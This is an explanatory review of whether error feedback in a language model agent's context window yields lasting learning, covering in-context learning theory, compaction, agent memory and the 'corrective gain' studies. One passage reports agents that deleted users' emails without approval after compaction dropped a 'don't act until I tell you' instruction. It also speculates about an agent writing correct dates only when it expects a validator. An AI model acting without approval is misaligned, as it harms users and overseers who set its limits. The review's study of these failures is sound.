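# Whether corrective feedback in the context window produces lasting learning in language model agents

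## How a language model agent receives a correction

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change while people use the model. On its own, a model cannot open a file, send an order or find out whether its answer was right. A *language model agent* combines a model with a second program, the *harness*, that can do these things. The harness sends the model text, carries out any actions specified in the reply, and returns the results as more text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any operation the harness can run on request, such as a web search or a database entry. Florida Atlantic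 University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a page for beginners, gives the formula agent = model + harness.

When an agent's output fails a check, the harness usually adds the reason to the text the model will read next, and the model tries again. The second try often passes, and engineers readily describe this as learning. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, changed its rules on error messages partly because models "can learn from tool input validation error messages", according to its *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*. The word "learn" may promise too much, because the correction doesn't change the model's weights, so any change in the model's behavior has to come from the added text. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

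### One order, two attempts

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to file purchase orders. Someone in the laboratory writes, "Please order 40 boxes of sterile gloves for the cell culture room, to arrive by 14 March 2027." The agent must fill in a form with an item, a quantity, a delivery date, a department code and a supplier. Before any order goes out, it must pass a *validator*, a program or model that accepts or rejects an agent's output against stated criteria. This validator is a short program that checks whether the date has the form YYYY-MM-DD and whether the department code is on the company's list. It does not check whether the supplier suits the request.

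The loop begins when the harness assembles the context. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each call must include all the text the model should use in its reply. The *context window* is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. Its maximum length is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context window* lists several current models with windows of one million tokens. For the glove order, the context window holds the company's standing instructions, a description of the filing tool and the laboratory's message. Commercial products load a good deal of text before the user types anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, first loads instruction files, saved notes and the names of its tools, according to the same document.

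Next the model writes an action, which is a structured text request to run the filing tool with five values. No order has been sent yet. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision".

The harness then runs the validator. Many toolkits do part of this work before the tool's own code starts: Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors* explains that its software compares each value with the declared type and returns an error the model can read and correct. In the example the model has written the date as 14/03/2027 and the department as LAB. Both fail, and the validator returns a *rejection message*:

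> Order rejected. Delivery date "14/03/2027" must have the form YYYY-MM-DD. Department code "LAB" is not on the list; valid codes are FAC-10, LAB-20 and OFF-30.

The harness appends the message to the context, where the refused attempt usually stays too. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a loop in which each rejection adds two messages, the refused response word for word and then the feedback on it. The input to the model's second call therefore includes the wrong date next to the rule it broke.

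The model sees a correction only if the harness appends it to the context, and harnesses have not always done so. Under the older reading of the Model Context Protocol, a tool could report a bad value through a channel that the harness intercepted, so the model never received the reason. The Model Context Protocol proposal describes this happening in Cursor, a program for writing code. When a user named only a day and month, Cursor typically sent a date in 2024, and then sent the same request three times because nothing in its context explained the refusal. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current text of the standard, lists a date in the wrong format among the errors that harnesses should pass on to the model.

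Finally the model makes its next attempt. The weights are identical, and what differs is the context. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine models with rules, points out that at temperature zero, a setting that removes the randomness from the choice of words, a model gives the same reply to the same input. Asking again without new text would then be pointless. With the rejection message in the window, the agent's second order looks like this:

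| Field | First attempt | Second attempt | What the validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Sterile gloves | Sterile gloves | Nothing |
| Quantity | 40 boxes | 40 boxes | Nothing |
| Delivery date | 14/03/2027 | 2027-03-14 | The form of the date |
| Department code | LAB | LAB-20 | Whether the code is on the list |
| Supplier | Brightwell Stationers | Brightwell Stationers | Nothing |

The validator accepts it and the harness sends it. The cell culture room has ordered its sterile gloves from a stationer.

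If the second order had failed too, the harness would have repeated the process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the validation loop. It ends when the check passes, or when the retry budget runs out and the problem goes to someone else. The book's version also keeps a log of every failure and includes it in each new prompt. *Hybrid AI Patterns* adds that the loop should stop when the model starts repeating itself.

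### Kinds of feedback

The message in the example came from a program and included the valid codes. Feedback can contain much less. With only a pass/fail verdict, the model would have received the word "rejected" and had to guess which of five fields was wrong.

Error output from programs such as compilers, test suites and format checks is richer and can be quite specific. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small language model into a phone app, reproduces a message that reads "word has 7 letters but we asked for 5", followed by a request for a different word. Such checks are appealing because they are consistent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls the test runner an "incorruptible critic", which is true only of what the tests cover. The purchasing validator will reject the code LAB however persuasive the writing, but it will also accept a stationer every time. Ray and Goyal (2026),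 in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, ran into this limit with 15 programming tasks, each with one visible test. One of their models passed the visible test on all 15 at its first attempt, so the harness had no failure to send back. One of those answers then failed the full set of tests, which the researchers had kept hidden.

A second model can comment on problems that nobody has managed to write a rule for. In *Simulate to Generalize*, a program catches malformed output and names the exact error, while a model acting as judge lists breaches of the task's rules and suggests repairs. Each check has its own retry limit. A model judge can be wrong, however, and a model that criticises its own work is even less reliable. The Florida Atlantic University page cites research in which models often failed to correct themselves without outside feedback, and *Hybrid AI Patterns*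 warns that unaided self-checking often makes the answer worse.

Corrections can also come from a person. A buyer who glances at the order can type "Brightwell sells stationery, use a laboratory supplier", adding a requirement that the validator has no rule for. But people are slow and expensive, and most agents are used so that nobody has to watch each order. A person can also turn a correction into an automatic check. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can install a small program that inspects each action before it runs. If the program rejects an action, the harness blocks it and shows the model the reason.

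All of these corrections reach the model as text in its context window, so how long a correction lasts depends less on who gave it than on what the harness does with that text afterwards.

### Where a correction can be kept

The first place is the context itself, where the rejection message remains after the retry succeeds. If the laboratory asks for pipettes ten minutes later in the same *session* (one continuous run of an agent), the model will read the date rule again along with the new request. Ending the session removes the message, because the next session starts with only what the harness loads into the window. Clearing the conversation between tasks also removes it.

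Harnesses also prune the context while a session is running. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older output with a short placeholder, but leaves the tool's name and the values the model sent. Rejection messages commonly arrive as tool output, so the purchasing agent could still see the order dated 14/03/2027 after the message refusing it had been removed. Even a message that stays in the window can become less effective, because models recall information less accurately as the window fills, a finding the Anthropic guide calls "context rot".

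When the window is nearly full, the harness uses a model to summarise the session so far and replaces the original text with the summary, a process called *compaction*. A correction remains in the window only if the summary includes it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states that anything the compaction discards "no longer reaches the LLM in future steps of the session".

Recent measurements suggest that summaries keep the goal of a task but lose the rules for pursuing it. Salle and colleagues ran agents on ProgramBench, a test in which the agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. The opening prompt prohibits copying the original and using the internet, and requires an original implementation. On average, about one of these three rules was missing from the summary after the first compaction, and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and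 agents, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This loss was hard to detect from the scores, which barely changed with how early compaction began for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge. The agents could reread their own files from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

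*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do after such a loss. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction right after compaction, the number fell to 13. Across their wider tests, the summaries kept 17% of users' standing instructions on average, though one commercial model kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material.

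Both groups studied instructions from users and task prompts, and a validator's message might be less likely to survive summarization. Anthropic says Claude Code's summaries preserve unresolved bugs and discard redundant tool output, and a date error that the agent fixed on its second attempt is already resolved. However, the accepted order may still be in the company's files, where the agent could look up the correctly written date.

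A correction is safer in a file outside the model that the harness loads back into the context. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent writes notes from a user's corrections, and people write separate instruction files. The documentation advises adding to the instruction files when "you type the same correction or clarification into chat that you typed last session". The main project file also survives compaction, because the harness rereads it from disk. Notes in these files, which builders call agent memory, last until somebody edits or deletes them. However, at the start of a session the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the agent's own notes, so a note can remain on disk but go unused. A loaded note is again only text in the window, and Anthropic states that Claude treats it as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance.

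The last place a correction can be stored is the model's weights. A developer can collect past corrections and train the model on them, after which the model might write 2027-03-14 without a reminder. Filing orders never changes the weights. That takes a separate training run, which most companies that use an agent neither perform nor control. Later training can overwrite the correction, and switching to a different model discards it.

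### What the successful retry leaves open

Suppose the glove order went out this morning and the session is still open. The context window holds a refused order, a rule about dates that applies to any order, a list of three department codes, and an accepted order made out to a stationer. This one success doesn't show how much the error message contributed or what, if anything, the agent learned. In *Less Is More*, the model complied more often when the retry prompt gave the reason for the refusal, but it often repeated the same word unless the prompt explicitly excluded it. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of models on interactive search tasks, found that retrying without showing the model any error worked better than giving it an informative message, because models that saw their errors often persisted in them. The purchasing agent's second attempt may have passed by chance. Even if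 the message helped, the agent could still fail on a contract with two dates, in a new session next week, or on every order where the supplier matters more than the date.

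## What would count as lasting learning

A purchasing agent that fixes one date has passed one check. Whether it has learned anything depends on its later orders, and those can go wrong in several ways. The claim that corrective feedback in the context window produces lasting learning therefore combines four conditions, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Next attempt:** with the rejection message in the context, the agent is less likely to repeat the error than on a retry without it.
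- **Transfer:** the agent also does better on cases that the correction did not mention.
- **Persistence:** the improvement remains after the rejection message has left the context.
- **Intended requirement:** the agent meets the aim behind the check, including where the validator doesn't test for it.

### How one condition can hold while the next fails

The glove order's retry may have been accepted by luck. A better test of the message's effect on the next attempt would be to run the same retry many times with the message and many times without it, then compare the failure rates. An order can also improve without passing, for instance if the agent fixes the date but still writes LAB.

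Suppose the message does help, and the laboratory then asks for a maintenance contract from 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2028, on a form with two date fields. The agent writes the start as 2027-04-01 and the end as 31/03/2028. The message named a single delivery date, and the agent has applied the rule to only one of the two dates, so transfer fails. Transfer is a matter of degree. Another glove order is close to the original case, and a form from a different department is further from it. The agent can also apply the rule too widely, for example by writing 2027-03-14 in letters to suppliers, where the company prefers "14 March 2027".

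Suppose the agent writes every date correctly, on every form, for the rest of Friday afternoon. On Monday a new session starts with an empty history, and the agent dates its first order 05/04/2027. The correction did not persist, but Friday's orders could not have shown this because the message was in the context window the whole time.

The department code example shows that an agent can meet the first three conditions without learning the company's rule, which is to charge each order to the department that placed it. After the correction, the agent saves the note "Use department code LAB-20", and the harness loads it into every session. Orders pass for months. Then the office asks for six chairs, the agent files them under LAB-20, and the validator accepts the order because LAB-20 is on the list. The retry worked, new orders passed and the improvement outlasted the session, but the agent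 charged the laboratory for the office's chairs.

Feedback can also fail on the next attempt but work on later ones, so measuring only the next attempt can miss learning as well as exaggerate it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes two commercial models that had each given a long answer to a question about the prices of pencils and erasers. When the user replied "be concise", one model shortened its explanation. The other said it would keep its responses concise but didn't rewrite its answer, which the researchers count as missing the user's obvious intent. If that model's later answers did become shorter, a test of only the next attempt would have missed the effect of the feedback.

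### How added text changes a model's output

Since the weights stay fixed, researchers have had to explain how text in the context can improve a model's answers. They have mostly studied prompts with a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one.

One explanation is that the model infers which task it is facing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that the sentences of a document usually belong together. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts biographies well must work out that it is reading one. The researchers call this hidden theme a concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers the concept behind the examples and continues with "Polish". In symbols:

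p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average over the concepts the model learned in training, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. Under the paper's conditions, the weights of wrong concepts shrink exponentially as the number of examples grows.

Suppose, using invented numbers for the glove order, that training left the model favoring day-first dates over year-first dates by nine to one. Suppose the rejection message is also a hundred times more likely to appear in a document that uses year-first dates than in one that uses day-first dates. With the message in context, the odds become 9 to 100, which gives the year-first form a probability of about 92%. If the harness deletes the message, the odds return to nine to one.

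Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial documents generated by hidden Markov models, which are statistical processes that move between unseen states. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in the training data. They trained small models on 1,000 documents built from five concepts, and accuracy rose with more and longer examples in the prompt. When they tested a model on five concepts absent from its training, in-context learning failed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical settings.

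A different explanation is that the model runs a small training procedure while it reads. Developers normally train models by *gradient descent*: they measure the error on some examples, calculate how each weight contributes to it, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. According to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a model can perform the equivalent of such a step during its forward pass, the run of calculations that turns input into output. Their test problem was linear regression, which means finding a matrix W that predicts each y from its x. One step of gradient descent changes W by

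ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where N is the number of examples, η sets the size of the step, and the bracket holds the error on example i. But W doesn't have to change. Replacing each target yᵢ with yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ has the same effect on the error, and the targets are part of the data flowing through the model. A simplified attention layer, the component that combines information from different parts of the input, can make this replacement.

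The researchers worked out weights that would do this, then trained small models on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples each. A trained single layer matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. They expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", and the details are still in dispute. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that models use a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. On either view, there are two time scales. Training slowly builds the procedure into the weights, and the procedure then runs on whatever examples are in the context.

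Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the effect of context as an implicit change to the weights. Let *a* be the output of the attention layer without a given piece of text, and δ the difference that the text makes to this output. The next layer multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix W. Removing the text and changing W by

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

leaves the result exactly as it was, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). The researchers checked the full version of this formula on a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, and the two calculations agreed to about a millionth.

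Dherin and colleagues stress that the computation with altered weights is "never performed on the hardware". The weight change also depends on the token that the model is processing, so no single fixed change can reproduce the effect of the text exactly. The formula holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network, so the equivalence alone is not evidence of learning. Better evidence is that the implicit changes reduced the error in a similar way to real training on the same regression examples. The researchers also combined the changes for many queries into one fixed "thought patch". In a one-layer model, the patch approximated the effect of the context on queries it was not fitted to. Installing such a patch would make a real and lasting change to the weights.

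All three accounts imply that the effect of a correction ends when its text leaves the context. The probabilities return to their earlier values, the inner training procedure has no examples to work on, and δ is zero, so the implicit weight change is also zero. The correction could still have a strong effect while its text is there. However, the experiments behind these accounts used number pairs and artificial sequences, with correct answers as examples, whereas a rejected purchase order leaves a wrong answer in the context, which the model may copy.

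### Whether in-context learning is learning

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes a definition from learning theory. A learner sees examples drawn from one distribution and has learned the task if, with high probability, it makes few errors on cases drawn from another. This is close to the transfer condition: the agent reads about a delivery date and must handle a contract. The definition places no limit on how the learner does it, so a model that only reads examples can qualify, and nothing in the definition requires the ability to last.

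To see how well models meet this standard, de Wynter tested four of them on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used artificial strings and symbols so that models had to rely on the examples more than on their training. One task was to check whether a string has an even number of zeros, and another was to calculate a vending machine's balance. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 16% for calculating the balance. Even closely related tasks differed by up to 31 percentage points. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than a rejection message contains. It fell as the test cases moved away from the examples, most steeply for prompts that had the model write out its reasoning in steps.

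De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024 and excluded reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to score higher but keep some of the same weaknesses. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

De Wynter first scored every answer in the wrong format as an error, then separated "compliance" with the format from "learning" the task. The same distinction applies to purchase orders. When the agent repaired the date in the glove order, it improved its compliance, because the laboratory's first message had already given it the right day.

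Much of the remaining dispute is about whether examples *teach* a model something or *elicit* an ability it already has. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) models training data as a mixture of hidden tasks and proves that, under mild assumptions, a model can learn these tasks efficiently from context. Its analysis favors eliciting, because it suggests that the model is mainly identifying the task. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) gives evidence of teaching. It found that models could learn truly novel tasks from labeled examples, although they struggled to overcome preferences acquired in training. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models learned unfamiliar abstract labels only when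 the test conditions matched those of training, so success with new labels may not show an ability to learn new tasks.

These positions are compatible if models do both. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) notes that a few English sentences paired with Spanish translations are enough to make a model translate, but could not possibly have taught it Spanish. The paper argues that models also do some "real learning" in context, by inferring functions from a range too large to be a fixed set of stored skills. The two abilities may even compete. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that training data with more weight on rare cases helps models choose the right task but, when data are limited, harms their performance on unseen tasks.

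A single rejection message can elicit knowledge the model already has and also teach it something new. YYYY-MM-DD is a widely used standard that a current model will have seen many times in training, so the message only has to prompt the model to use it. The code LAB-20 is specific to one company, so the model can't know it until the validator supplies it. Once the message is gone, a hint such as "use the standard date format" might be enough for the agent to recover the date rule, but it needs the actual list to recover the code.

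### Memory, compaction and weights

*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan) contrasts the permanent refinement of a model's weights with the "ephemeral" effect of in-context learning. This division is less clear for agents, because a harness can shorten a correction, or save it and put it back in the context later.

Anthropic's developer material treats compaction and agent memory as separate tools, one for long conversations and the other for continuity between sessions. Developers can replace the default compaction instructions so that the summary keeps what their agent needs. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) applies the word "learn" to agent memory. It says that for Claude to learn from experience, "it has to decide what's worth remembering before ...". A purchasing agent has the same difficulty when it decides whether to save a date error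 that it has already fixed.

Each mechanism calls for a different test of what is keeping the improvement alive:

| Mechanism | What carries the correction | A test with purchase orders |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The rejection message in the window | Delete the message and repeat the order |
| Compaction | A line in the summary | Remove that line and repeat the order |
| Agent memory | A note that the harness reloads | Start two new sessions, one without the note |
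| Weight change | The model itself | Start a new session with no record of the correction |

A correct date after compaction does not show that the learning lasted if the summary still contains the rule, because the correction is still in the context in shorter form.

### Three hard cases

An agent might get every date right when the harness loads its notebook, and get them wrong without it. Letta, a company that builds software for agents with memory, argues that today's agents "are weights plus context", so an agent can learn without any change to its weights. This is right about the agent, including its files, which meets the persistence condition. The model alone does not meet it, because it still makes the same mistake without the notebook. A company that orders gloves should know that the improvement depends on the file, but it mostly cares about the agent, and may even prefer a notebook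 because the file survives a change of model.

An evaluation should also check whether the notebook is responsible for the agent's performance. Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that an agent can complete 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. He recommends comparing the agent with an identical copy whose memory the operator wipes between tasks. If the copy writes dates just as well, the notebook has not helped the agent write them.

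An agent that uses the correct date format only while the validator runs is harder to classify. Suppose the ordering tool breaks, the agent sends its orders by email for a week, and its dates return to the old format, such as 14/03/2027. The agent may never have improved, and may have been getting the date wrong on each first attempt and fixing it after each rejection, while the company looked only at the accepted orders. Counting errors on first attempts would show this. Alternatively, the agent may have learned to use the correct format only when its context shows that a check is coming. Its first attempts through the tool would then be correct, and every test run through the tool would suggest lasting learning.

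Whether that second agent has failed depends on what the company wanted. If only the ordering tool needs year-first dates, ordinary dates in emails are fine. If the warehouse sorts all orders by date, including those that arrive by email, the agent has failed. The validator's rule doesn't show which case applies, so somebody has to state where the requirement applies before testing whether the agent has learned it.

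Finally, the agent may have known the date format all along and needed only a reminder. None of the four conditions requires the knowledge to be new. If an agent used to get dates wrong and now gets them right month after month, wherever they matter and without the message, the company has what it needed. The stronger claim that feedback *taught* the agent something requires a test with a rule that training could not have supplied. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes learning novel tasks from recovering tasks seen in training. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested the learning of novel tasks by changing the rules of mathematics and giving models examples of the new rules. The models could learn from the examples, but often failed.

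The company could run a simpler version of the test by replacing its department codes with new, arbitrary ones and checking whether the agent uses them correctly after one rejection. For the date, it could send back only "check the date format", without mentioning YYYY-MM-DD. If the agent then writes 2027-03-14 as reliably as it does after the full message, it had already learned the format before the correction.

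## Does a recorded failure make the same mistake less likely?

After the validator rejected the glove order, the agent's context contained the wrong date, 14/03/2027, twice: once in the order and once in the rejection message that quoted it. The message could make the model less likely to write that date on the next attempt. But language models also tend to copy strings from their context, so repeating the date could make the same mistake more likely. We would need to measure the error rate to know which effect is stronger.

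### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared the probability that a model writes a failed action before and after the failure enters its context. The difference is the *corrective gain*:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + error)

Here *a* is the failed action, C is the context before the attempt, and π is the probability that the model writes exactly that action. In the last term, the context also contains the attempt and its error message. G is positive if this record made the action less likely, as the harness's designer intended, and negative if it made a repeat more likely, which Gumaan calls *feedback inversion*.

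The record adds both the text of the action and the news that it failed. To separate the two, Gumaan also scored each action after a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", in place of the error:

copying = log π(a | C + a + neutral reply) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C + a + error) − log π(a | C + a + neutral reply)

Adding the two lines cancels the neutral term, so −G = copying + meaning. If a model responded to errors as intended, the meaning term would be large and negative.

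For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model tested, the copying term on tool calls was 11.67 nats and the meaning term was 2.24 nats. G is the negative of their sum, −13.91 nats. Most of the increase came from having the failed call in the context. The error message added a little more, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again.

A *nat* is the unit of a natural logarithm, so raising a log-probability by one nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. Across all six models in the test, G averaged −1.03 nats per token of the failed call, which means each token became about 2.8 times as likely on average (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8). These factors multiply along the call. SmolLM2-1.7B averaged −0.71 nats per token, which only doubles each token's probability but makes a 20-token call about a million times as likely. A repeat that started at one in a trillion could still be improbable after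 that increase, so Gumaan also reports how often a model would actually repeat the failed call.

### What six small models did

The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters and came from four families. One set of tests simulated an office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan took correct tool calls and broke each in a fixed way, for example by dropping an argument or writing a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool required 2026-09-19, so the mistakes were the same for every model. The other set, run on three of the models, used short Python programs with one deliberate fault each and error text from the Python interpreter.

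G was negative for every model in both settings, and on at least 90% of the individual tool-call items. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. In program repair, the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error message pushed the model away from the faulty program, but far too weakly to offset the copying.

Gumaan then compared the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Under *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes the most probable token, exact repeats rose from 0% to an average of 19% of items. The rate differed widely between model families. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call on 43%, 41% and 27% of items, one Qwen model did so on 3%, and the remaining two models never did.

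The likely mechanism is an *induction head*, a component that finds an earlier place in the context where the current text also appeared and raises the probability of whatever came next there. When the purchasing agent starts its second order and reaches the date field, the closest match is the date field of the refused order, which was followed by 14/03/2027. An induction head would raise the probability of that date whether the validator had refused or accepted the order.

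Copying also raises the probability of the corrected call, which shares most of its text with the failed one. In the tool-call tests, the log-probability of the correct call rose by 4.30 nats, but that of the failed call rose about four times as much. The effect also depended on the exact string, since the failed call was 13.71 nats less likely when the context recorded a different failed call instead.

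Gumaan also tested changes to the record on two of the models. Shortening or expanding the error message did not measurably affect repetition, though a more informative message may still help the retry succeed. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely, and recording the same failure twice added 3.33 nats. The glove validator's message quotes both wrong values, which by this measure makes a repeat slightly more likely.

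Harnesses that prune old error messages but keep the calls that caused them create something close to the neutral-reply condition by accident.

### Whose mistake is it?

The study has one author, who tested small models on mistakes he constructed himself. The constructed mistakes matter most for interpreting the results. Before the failure entered the context, greedy decoding produced none of the faulty calls, so the models would not have made these errors by themselves at that setting. The purchasing agent, by contrast, wrote 14/03/2027 because its model was likely to write that.

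Gumaan (2026) tested the difference in a follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, which gave eight small models positions from Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Connect Four and Othello. With constructed mistakes, G was again negative on average, at −1.38 nats per token, although only four of the eight models clearly showed inversion. Llama-3.2-1B, which had shown inversion with tool calls, showed the opposite effect in the games. But when the failed move was among the model's own top three, G was +1.34. Greedy decoding chose 66% of those moves before the failure and 32% after it.

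The sign of G depended on how likely the move had been at the start:

| Probability of the move before the attempt | G per token | Greedy choice before | After a record quoting the move | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | −2.62 | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | +1.68 | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Once the move was in the context, its probability settled near a level that depended little on its starting probability. A move that had been one nat more likely than another before the attempt was only 0.18 nats more likely afterwards. Improbable moves therefore became more likely, and probable moves less likely. Any change to the context would weaken the link with the starting probability somewhat, so Gumaan compared the usual record with one that described the failure but left out the move. With that description, a one-nat difference shrank only to 0.75 nats, so most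 of the weakening came from writing the move down.

This changes how the tool-call experiment applies to an agent in use. An agent's own errors are, almost by definition, things it was likely to write, and recording such errors made repetition less likely, though greedy decoding still repeated about a third of the models' own likely mistakes. The larger danger in the original numbers applies to errors that enter the context from elsewhere, such as a bad example in the instructions or another agent's failed call. Gumaan did not repeat the analysis by starting probability on tool calls, so applying the game results to purchase orders is an inference.

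Training also affects the result. Gumaan followed OLMo 2 1B through the stages of its training. The inversion was already there in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and most of it disappeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This fits with the idea that models pick up a habit of copying in early training and that later training can weaken it, though the evidence comes from only one model of one size.

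### Larger models

Among the three SmolLM2 models in the tool-call test, the inversion became milder with size, from −23.92 nats at 135 million parameters to −13.91 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this estimate but rejects it, because leaving out one model at a time moves it anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

A later direct measurement on larger models had the opposite sign. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, calculated corrective gain for open models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. It averaged +0.45 nats per token in their smaller group (3 to 35 billion) and +0.52 in their larger group (27 to 70 billion). Recording a failed call therefore reduced the probability of each token in that call to roughly 60% of its earlier value, on average. In about 12% of items, the record made the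 failed call more likely. The researchers describe this calculation as exploratory, and they could not score the Gemma 4 models.

The two tests differ in more than model size, so they don't establish that feedback inversion ends somewhere below 3 billion parameters. Woo and colleagues used invented requests, such as looking up a meter reading, and many of the failed calls were sensible but met a temporary fault or were refused permission. A capable model would probably have rated such calls as likely from the start, and the game results suggest that likely actions produce a positive gain even in small models. Running Gumaan's broken calls on an 8-billion-parameter model would show whether the difference comes from model size or the kind of call.

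A positive gain isn't always desirable either. Avoiding whatever has just failed makes sense after an error like a badly formatted date, but after a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the right response is often to send the same request again. In one of Woo and colleagues' experiments, with the error left in its usual place, five of the six models repeated the request in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

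Neither study calculated corrective gain for a commercial frontier model. The nearest evidence is behavioral and comes from *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count or words that must appear. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 met all the rules on about 99% or more of the tasks. The twelve smaller models that the researchers ran themselves averaged 39%.

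Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one, even though the model had received an exact account of what was wrong. This can't establish whether the corrective gain is positive or negative, because the researchers did not compare these runs with runs that lacked the feedback, and counting only failures selects for runs that got stuck. Most of the failures also came from the smaller models. Still, the repeated drafts show that accurate feedback does not prevent repetition in models well above Gumaan's range.

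*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) found a similar difference between two models that received tool errors. The larger model needlessly repeated a failed request once in each of the two conditions where the error message didn't include what to do next, and never when it did. The smaller model needlessly repeated failed requests 23 to 26 times in each of four conditions, including those where the message included the right action.

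### Ways of recording a failure

If the text of the failed action invites copying, the harness could change how it records the failure. Gumaan compared several methods by letting one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps for each:

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
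|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Blocks strings that have already failed | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Describes the failure and blocks the string | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

A description for the glove order might read "attempt 1 failed: the date was badly formatted". The program that raised the error can write this without querying a model again. Across all six models, replacing the quoted call with a description removed 76% of the inversion. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well on the two models Gumaan tested with it, so the benefit came from leaving the call out. In the games, however, the description worked less well than the usual record at stopping moves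 the model strongly favored, as the earlier table shows.

During generation, the harness blocks a failed call by banning its last token once the model has written everything before it. It doesn't ban the first token because the corrected call usually starts the same way. Blocking stops exact repeats very effectively, but it can't show the model what to do instead. In one task, the blocked model kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. In the games, blocked models replaced one illegal move with another.

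The "do not repeat" instruction did not measurably change the probability of a repeat, perhaps because the string itself influences the model more. The instruction did coincide with four more solved tasks out of 24, which Gumaan reports without an explanation. Describing and blocking reduced repetition but did not increase the number of solved tasks, partly because 18% of this small model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness needed a tool call.

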